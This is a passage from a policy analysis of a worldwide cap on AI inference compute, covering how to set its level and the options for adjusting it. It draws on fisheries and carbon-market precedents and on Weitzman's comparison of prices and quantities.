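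Decisions by the laboratories could also speed up or slow the growth in use. New models bring sudden increases; Tencent's Hunyuan 3 drew 68 times as many token calls in its first week as its predecessor had. A laboratory that held back a release for safety reasons would postpone such an increase. Pichai told Kantrowitz that Google took longer than usual to release Argon, given its capabilities. Training also competes with serving for chips. Pichai said that Google's cloud business was giving up short-term revenue so that the company could use the computing capacity to develop its most advanced models. If developers stopped training for a year, they could serve more requests with the same chips, and prices would fall. But a long pause would also mean fewer new and better models, which are a large part of why demand keeps rising.

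## Where to set the cap and how to adjust it

No proposal gives a figure for a worldwide serving cap, so negotiators would have to choose one. They could base it on how much compute serving uses now, how much it is likely to use in 2030, or how much they consider safe. Because demand is growing so fast, the rule for adjusting the cap would soon matter more than its initial level.

### Present use, future use and tolerable risk

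A cap at present use would not require anyone to cut back on its first day, which makes it the easiest level to negotiate. But nobody knows how much computation serving uses. The chips running at the end of 2025 could perform at most 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP a year. If serving occupied half of them at 30 percent of their peak, it used about 0.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP. If it occupied 80 percent of them at 60 percent of their peak, it used 2.4 × 10²⁹. These percentages are guesses. At a growth rate of 3.4-fold a year, use would rise from the lower total to the higher one in about eleven months.

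The companies would supply most of the figures, and each would gain from reporting high use if it received permits in proportion to past use. A provider could even run idle chips on worthless work until the baseline date. Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery shows how much a baseline can grow. Jarrett reports in *Changes in Fleet Capacity and Ownership of Harvesting Rights* that its managers stopped admitting new boats in 1977, but set such liberal criteria for existing operators that they issued 292 licences. Only 145 trawlers had fished there the year before. Negotiators could avoid some of this inflation by choosing a baseline date that has already passed.

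Setting a cap at the level expected for 2030 requires a forecast of what users will want and what companies can build. If AI spending stays flat after 2026, the world will have about 14 times its 2025 compute by the end of 2030. If spending rises 70 percent a year, it will have about 64 times. A cap at 14 times the 2025 level would restrict nobody before the end of 2030 if spending stays flat. With 70 percent annual growth, the cap would start to restrict compute in early 2029 and would block more than three quarters of the chips by the end of 2030. A cap that equals an accurate forecast changes nothing, so this approach makes sense mainly as protection against growth much faster than expected.

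To set a cap by tolerable risk, negotiators would have to know how much harm a given amount of inference could cause. The nearest precedent is a limit on training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, which MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains. The aim is to let the world have the most advanced AI it can without substantially more catastrophic risk, but nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model. MIRI therefore recommends caution and sets the limit far below the training compute of today's best models, at a level that costs around a million dollars to reach. The limit also allows for one or two years of better algorithms before an agreement could take effect.

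Any level has drawbacks. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that a training threshold above the current frontier allows abilities that are hard to predict, one at the frontier may already allow dangerous abilities, and one below it may burden developers unnecessarily.

This reasoning is harder to apply to serving, because some harms need very little of the total compute. A model with 32 billion active parameters performs 6.4 × 10¹² FLOP/s when it processes 100 tokens a second. A hundred thousand agents running at that speed would need only about 650 H100-equivalents at full use, compared with the 16 million running at the end of 2025. If that many agents could automate AI research or break into computer networks, no worldwide cap near present use would stop them. A cap on total compute can only restrain harms that require a large share of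 it, such as the replacement of much of the human workforce. Negotiators would have to specify which harm they wanted to prevent before they could calculate a cap.

### How long headroom lasts

If desired operations grow by a constant factor each year, the time before a cap binds is

years = ln(cap ÷ present use) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor)

The table applies this to growth rates from the earlier projections. The 3.4-fold rate is the growth of the world's serving capacity, and the tenfold rate is Epoch AI's estimate of demand growth. The other three combine the growth of Google's API traffic with different assumptions about operations per token.

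| Yearly growth in desired operations | Cap at present use | Cap at 10 times present use | Cap at 100 times present use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold | Binds at once | 6.8 years | 13.7 years |
| 2.7-fold | Binds at once | 2.3 years | 4.6 years |
| 3.4-fold | Binds at once | 1.9 years | 3.8 years |
| 4.6-fold | Binds at once | 1.5 years | 3.0 years |
| 10-fold | Binds at once | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |

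After four years, desired operations would be about 134 times present use if they grew 3.4-fold a year and 10,000 times if they grew tenfold. That 75-fold difference is larger than most disputes about the starting level would involve. A delegation that negotiated twice as much headroom would gain about seven months before demand reached the cap at 3.4-fold growth, and less than four months at tenfold growth.

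The fastest rates in the table cannot last until 2030, because chip production could not keep up. The world's compute would grow about 6-fold from the end of 2026 to the end of 2030 if spending stays flat, and about 26-fold if spending rises 70 percent a year. If serving keeps a constant share of the chips, a cap at ten times the 2026 level would bind in late 2029 with rising spending and not before 2031 with flat spending. A cap at 100 times the 2026 level would not bind in either case, and it would have no effect this decade unless investment grew far faster than it has.

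### Should the cap rise or fall?

Two groups that both accept a cap could want opposite changes to it. People who want AI to stay affordable would raise it as demand grows. They can argue that a fixed cap would hurt those who do not use AI yet. If permits were allocated by present use, most would probably go to the countries and companies that already have chips, and a school in a poor country that took up AI in 2029 would have to outbid them. As the price rose, the poorest users would drop out first, although their use is no more dangerous than anyone else's.

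A tightening cap would also be harder to keep in force, because a rising permit price increases the reward for cheating and governments would face growing pressure from their voters and companies. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that a state that broke such an agreement would mainly suffer a loss of reputation. On that assumption, a state would be more likely to break the agreement if the terms could not adjust enough when its view of AI's risks and benefits changed.

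People who want to hold AI's total capability constant would lower the cap as algorithms improve. They would argue that governments limit operations only because of what AI can do with them. If operations per task fall threefold a year, an unchanged cap supports 81 times as many tasks after four years, including more of the fraud, intrusions and autonomous research that the governments wanted to limit. The models would also be better, so some of those tasks would be ones that no system could do when the governments signed the agreement.

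*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that regulators have to lower a training compute threshold as soon as a developer could train a catastrophically dangerous model beneath it. If a single consumer graphics chip were eventually enough to train such a model, limits on compute would stop working altogether.

In *Compute accounting technical details*, the appendices to his essay, Aguirre proposes that an international agency be able to "if necessary to compensate for better algorithms etc., lower the computation limit". The agency could also raise the limit if that is safe, and he suggests provable guarantees as the standard. His limits apply to each system, but an agency could be given the same power over a worldwide total.

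Under the capped-price formula from the simple model, the two groups disagree only about whether the cap should change with the scale of demand. To keep the price per task constant, the cap has to change in proportion to A × o, the scale of demand times the operations per task, but to keep the number of tasks constant, it has to change in proportion to o alone. More efficient models lower the required cap in both cases.

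The table shows the results after four years for a cap that only just binds at the start. It assumes that demand at unchanged prices grows 2.6-fold a year, as Google's recent growth and Zhu's price index suggest, and that the elasticity is 1.1. All figures are multiples of their starting values.

| Aim of the rule | Cap, if operations per task fall 1.7-fold a year | Price per task | Cap, if they fall 3.2-fold a year | Price per task |
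|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the cap fixed | 1 | 4.7 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Hold the price per task | 5.5 | 1 | 0.44 | 1 |
| Hold the number of tasks | 0.12 | 32 | 0.01 | 32 |

With the faster efficiency gains, even people who want to keep the price of a task constant could accept a cap that shrinks by more than half. Their cap would still be 46 times as large as one that keeps the number of tasks constant, because demand would have grown 46-fold. Keeping the price constant is also a modest goal, since tasks would have become much cheaper without a cap.

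A high permit price does little to screen out harmful uses, even if most of the additional tasks under a fixed cap are harmless and banks and network defenders get more done as well. Scarce permits go to whoever pays most, so a criminal who expects to steal a million dollars can outbid a student. A hostile government may not care about the price at all.

This also weakens the case for lowering the cap, because students would lose access long before criminals did. Cutting the cap to 12 percent of what the 2025 stock could perform would still leave enough for about 300 million agents of the kind described above. Lowering the cap is a sensible response to harms that grow with the total amount of work AI does, but governments would need controls on particular models and users to address harms that a small number of capable agents could cause.

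### A fixed number

Under a fixed cap, inspectors only have to count operations or chips, but even that is difficult. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation adopted today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. All the other rules require the same count plus some further measurement.

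Companies can get round a fixed limit by shifting to whatever it doesn't cover. Ansari cites four ways a developer could build a frontier model while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing ones, expanding a model, or having it compute more at inference. A serving cap would limit the last of these, but would encourage developers to use more compute in training so that each answer needs less. An installed-capacity cap would also favour chips with faster memory. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues addresses a related problem by monitoring clusters that exceed a limit on either computing capacity or memory.

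For decades, many fisheries regulators have limited the number of boats or the days they may fish, while the boats keep getting better at finding and catching fish. Palomares and Pauly (2019) analysed more than 50 studies of this "technological creep" and found that catching power rose by an average of 2 percent a year, according to the University of British Columbia. At that rate, ten boats catch as much as twenty would have caught 35 years before. Another review, *Technological development in fisheries management*, puts the gain at 3.2 percent a year, which doubles catching power in 22 years. Both reviews found that managers often ignore this gain.

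To limit its fleet's catching capacity, the Northern Prawn Fishery required each trawler from 1984 to hold tradable units in proportion to the size of its hull and the power of its engine. The managers bought back units and in April 1993 made every owner surrender about 31 percent of those remaining. By Jarrett's count, the total fell from 133,269 to 53,844, about 60 percent. Some owners freed units by fitting engines with a lower power rating. Others built new trawlers that caught more than the old ones but needed fewer units. After 1993 the number of units stayed the same, but the fleet's catching capacity rose substantially, and both species of tiger prawn were overfished.

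Dichmont (2023), in *Management strategies for an input controlled fishery*, confirms that better efficiency fully offset the earlier cuts, and that the tiger prawns did not recover until a major reduction in 2001. By then the managers had switched from counting hulls and engines to counting fishing gear, with a cut of about 15 percent from what boats had towed in 1997. The earlier scheme controlled the number of units much better than it controlled fishing, but it had some benefit, because fewer boats shared the catch and the average boat went from a loss in 1989–90 to a healthy profit in 1997–98.

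AI would put a fixed cap under far more strain than fishing does. If operations per task fall 1.7-fold a year, AI gains as much efficiency in 16 months as fishing boats do in 35 years. Whether that makes the cap a failure depends on its purpose. A fishery limits boats to protect a stock of prawns, so better boats defeat the purpose. More efficient models would also defeat a serving cap if governments wanted to limit what AI does in total, but they would help if governments mainly wanted to stop the growth of data centres.

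### A scheduled path

Governments could agree in advance how the cap will change, for example that it doubles every year. Nobody then has to measure demand or efficiency, and companies can plan their data centres. But errors in the original forecast compound. If the cap doubles each year and desired operations grow 3.4-fold a year, after four years users want about eight times what the cap allows. If desired operations grow only 1.4-fold a year, the cap is by then about four times what users want.

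Most of the gaming would happen before the agreement is signed, when companies and governments would produce whatever forecasts supported the path they preferred for the cap. Later, the scheduled increases could cause trouble because providers would hold back large jobs until the date of an increase and buy chips in advance. Finke similarly argues that developers who expect a time-limited training restriction to lapse can spend the waiting time preparing for a surge. Monthly increases of 6 percent would double the cap in a year and give providers little reason to wait.

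The agreement would also have to specify whether providers may save unused permits. Carbon markets usually allow this because warming depends mostly on total emissions over many years. With AI, saved permits could let one provider run a very large number of agents at once, which a cap on yearly use is supposed to prevent. Permits that expire after a few months would be safer but would make prices more volatile.

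### Indexing to operations per task

An indexed cap replaces the forecast with a measurement. To hold the number of tasks constant, the rule would be

next year's cap = this year's cap × operations per task now ÷ operations per task a year ago

A technical body would choose a basket of tasks, such as repairing a program or summarising a contract. Each year, independent testers would measure how many operations each provider's models needed for these tasks and average the results, weighted by market share. Providers would have to disclose enough about their models for the testers to count the operations. A task that models have only just become able to do would have no figure for the previous year, so it could enter the basket only after a year.

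To hold the price per task constant, the body would also have to multiply the cap by the growth in demand at unchanged prices. Nobody can observe this growth directly, and the estimates in the earlier table of demand shifts range from a slight fall to a 7.7-fold yearly rise, depending on the elasticity and the data.

Even the efficiency index could be badly wrong. Suppose operations per task fall 1.7-fold a year but the testers report 3.2-fold, perhaps because developers have trained small models to do well on the basket. After four years, a cap meant to hold the number of tasks constant would allow only about a thirteenth as many. Fisheries scientists measure a much slower change, and they still have to revise their figures. Parker, Deng and colleagues (2023) reviewed the measure for the Australian regulator in *Revision of the NPF fishing power data series and model*, almost forty years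 after the prawn fishery introduced its units.

Providers would know more than the testers and would have reason to mislead them, because the cap shrinks when measured operations fall. A provider could keep its most efficient model out of the tests, or make the model use more operations than necessary on tasks it recognised. A single company would still gain from improving its own models. If a provider with a tenth of the market halved its operations per task, the cap would fall by about 5 percent, and that provider could complete 1.9 times as many tasks. Its competitors would each lose 5 percent. The industry as a whole would gain nothing, so companies would have less reason to share efficient methods and more reason to lobby against the index.

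The count also depends on whether it includes the training that reduced the compute a model needs to run. Aguirre would trace every computation that could have affected an output, including the training of a larger model that taught a smaller one. His method leaves out models that a person tried and discarded, so a developer could run thousands of trials, have someone pick the best and report only that one. For a serving cap, inspectors would also have to decide how to divide the training compute among billions of answers.

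In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) observed that the ideal instruction to an industry would be a schedule that names the right quantity for every state of the world. He considered this infeasible because the relevant conditions are hard to quantify, often only the producer knows them, and they would have changed by the time anyone finished the schedule. An index is a crude version of such a schedule. It is most useful where the measurement is easy and companies cannot influence it, and operations per task meets neither condition well.

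### Extra permits above a price ceiling

With a price ceiling, the regulator doesn't have to measure efficiency. It auctions permits and sells more if the price passes an agreed level. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, a carbon market for power plants in the northeastern United States, added a reserve of extra permits for this purpose in 2014. It offered 5 million that year at a trigger price of $4, and buyers took them all at the first auction. In 2015 it offered 10 million at $6, which also sold out. A reserve holds the price down only until it runs out, and by December the price had reached $7.50. Since 2021, California's carbon market has offered unlimited extra permits at its ceiling price.

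A limited reserve would run out much sooner in AI than in the carbon market. The 5 million allowances were between 5 and 6 percent of that market's 2014 cap. If desired operations grow 3.4-fold a year, even a reserve of 10 percent would cover only four weeks of growth. An unlimited reserve would keep the price at the ceiling, but the cap would no longer limit the quantity once the price reached that level.

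The ceiling also needs the right unit, because an operation accomplishes more every year, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide always causes the same warming. In the earlier example where demand doubles and the elasticity is 1.2, an operation becomes worth 2.1 times as much in a year while the price per task falls by 29 percent. A ceiling in dollars per operation would release more permits even though users were paying less per task. Setting it in dollars per task would avoid this, but the regulator would then have to measure operations per task after all.

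A large provider could push the price towards the ceiling by buying more permits than it needed, leaving them unused until the price passed the trigger, and then buying the reserve as well. Limits on the share any one buyer may hold would make this harder. Expectations can also move the price. In the prawn fishery, a unit cost at most A$100 on the open market in 1985 and A$6,500 in 2000. Jarrett attributes much of the rise to owners who bought units ahead of planned cuts and rule changes. Those units were lasting rights, so their price reflected what owners expected for years ahead. If permits expired soon after they were sold, the auction price would reflect present scarcity more closely.

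Whether governments should let a price override a quantity depends on how the harm grows. Weitzman compared two ways of regulating when nobody knows exactly what compliance will cost. With a fixed quantity, such as a cap, the cost is uncertain. With a fixed price, such as a fee per operation, the quantity is. The expected advantage of the price is approximately

σ² × (C″ + B″) ÷ (2 × C″²)

Here σ² measures uncertainty about the marginal cost, the cost of one further unit of restriction. C″ is how steeply that cost rises as the restriction tightens, and B″, which is negative, is how steeply the benefit of a further unit falls. Setting a quantity is therefore better than setting a price when the benefits curve more sharply than the costs. Weitzman's example is a rescue operation that needs a certain number of aircraft. Too few would mean disaster, so the organiser should order that number directly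 rather than offer a price and see how many come.

For a serving cap, the cost in the formula is the value users lose, and the benefit is the harm avoided. A price is better if harm rises steadily with computation, as the number of AI-written scam messages might, while a firm cap is better if harm jumps when computation passes some level. The case for a cap is much weaker when nobody knows where that level is. If it is equally likely to fall anywhere between one and a hundred times present use, each further unit of computation in that range adds the same expected harm, so a price is better under the formula.

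However, Weitzman adds in a footnote that a quantity limit gains an advantage over a price if the costs and benefits of restriction tend to be high at the same time. More capable models would probably raise both, because users would pay more for each operation and a misused operation could do more damage. A price ceiling would then release permits when they were most dangerous. Weitzman's formula also assumes fairly small uncertainty, so with forecasts 75-fold apart it can only suggest which instrument is better, not by how much. On balance it supports a limited reserve more than an unlimited one, and a limited reserve can still correct a modest misjudgement of demand.

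### Periodic review

A review lets people weigh evidence that no formula includes. Finke is the fullest discussion of when to relax an AI limit, although it concerns limits on training. It grades possible conditions on how accurately they capture the risk, how easily states can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether earlier treaties offer a precedent. None scores high on both accuracy and verifiability. A fixed time limit is easy to verify but does not measure risk. Progress in safety research and in society's preparedness would be the most accurate condition, but experts would have to judge whether it had been met.

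Earlier treaties offer little guidance. Finke examined agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for when it should end. Most of their exit clauses cover states that want to leave before the goal is reached. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 most closely resembles a compute cap because it set numerical limits on ships not yet built. Several parties violated it, some only in spirit, and Japan eventually gave notice that it would withdraw.

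Finke recommends a five-year period in which the signatories set up a new organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If they cannot agree on the conditions by the end of it, they may extend the agreement for two years or end it. A state could withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre.

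The level of a serving cap would need review at least once a year, separately from the slower decision about whether to have a cap at all. Five years may be a reasonable time to agree on what would make AI safe enough, but desired operations, growing 3.4-fold a year, would increase about 450-fold in that time. They would grow 50 percent even in the four months of a withdrawal notice. The EU AI Act offers some precedent for quick changes, since it lets the European Commission amend the Act's training threshold without a new law. A fixed training threshold also needs revising as more models cross it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, which could strain the regulators who have to supervise them.

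Frequent reviews give interest groups more chances to influence the cap. Weitzman noted that an agency that can change its policy instrument easily may also give in to special interests more easily than a legislature would. Finke expects pressure from both sides. Companies would work to satisfy the letter of any condition for relaxing the limit, whether or not the risk had fallen. If the condition were an absence of AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause one.

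The default when reviewers fail to agree would matter a great deal. If the old cap stays in force, governments that want a tighter limit gain by blocking every proposal, because the same cap becomes more restrictive as demand rises. If the cap lapses, blocking benefits governments that want no limit. Adjusting the cap by a modest amount each year under a published formula, unless the reviewers agree otherwise, would give both sides less reason to block proposals.

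Fishery managers can judge a limit by estimating the stock it protects. Dichmont explains that from 2001 to 2004 the prawn managers aimed for at least a 70 percent chance that the spawning stock of tiger prawns was large enough to support the maximum sustainable catch. Because scientists could estimate the stock, the managers could tell that their limit on boats had failed, and they cut it again. AI has no equivalent survey; incident counts come closest, but Finke considers a quiet period under a restriction only weak evidence that relaxing it would be safe.
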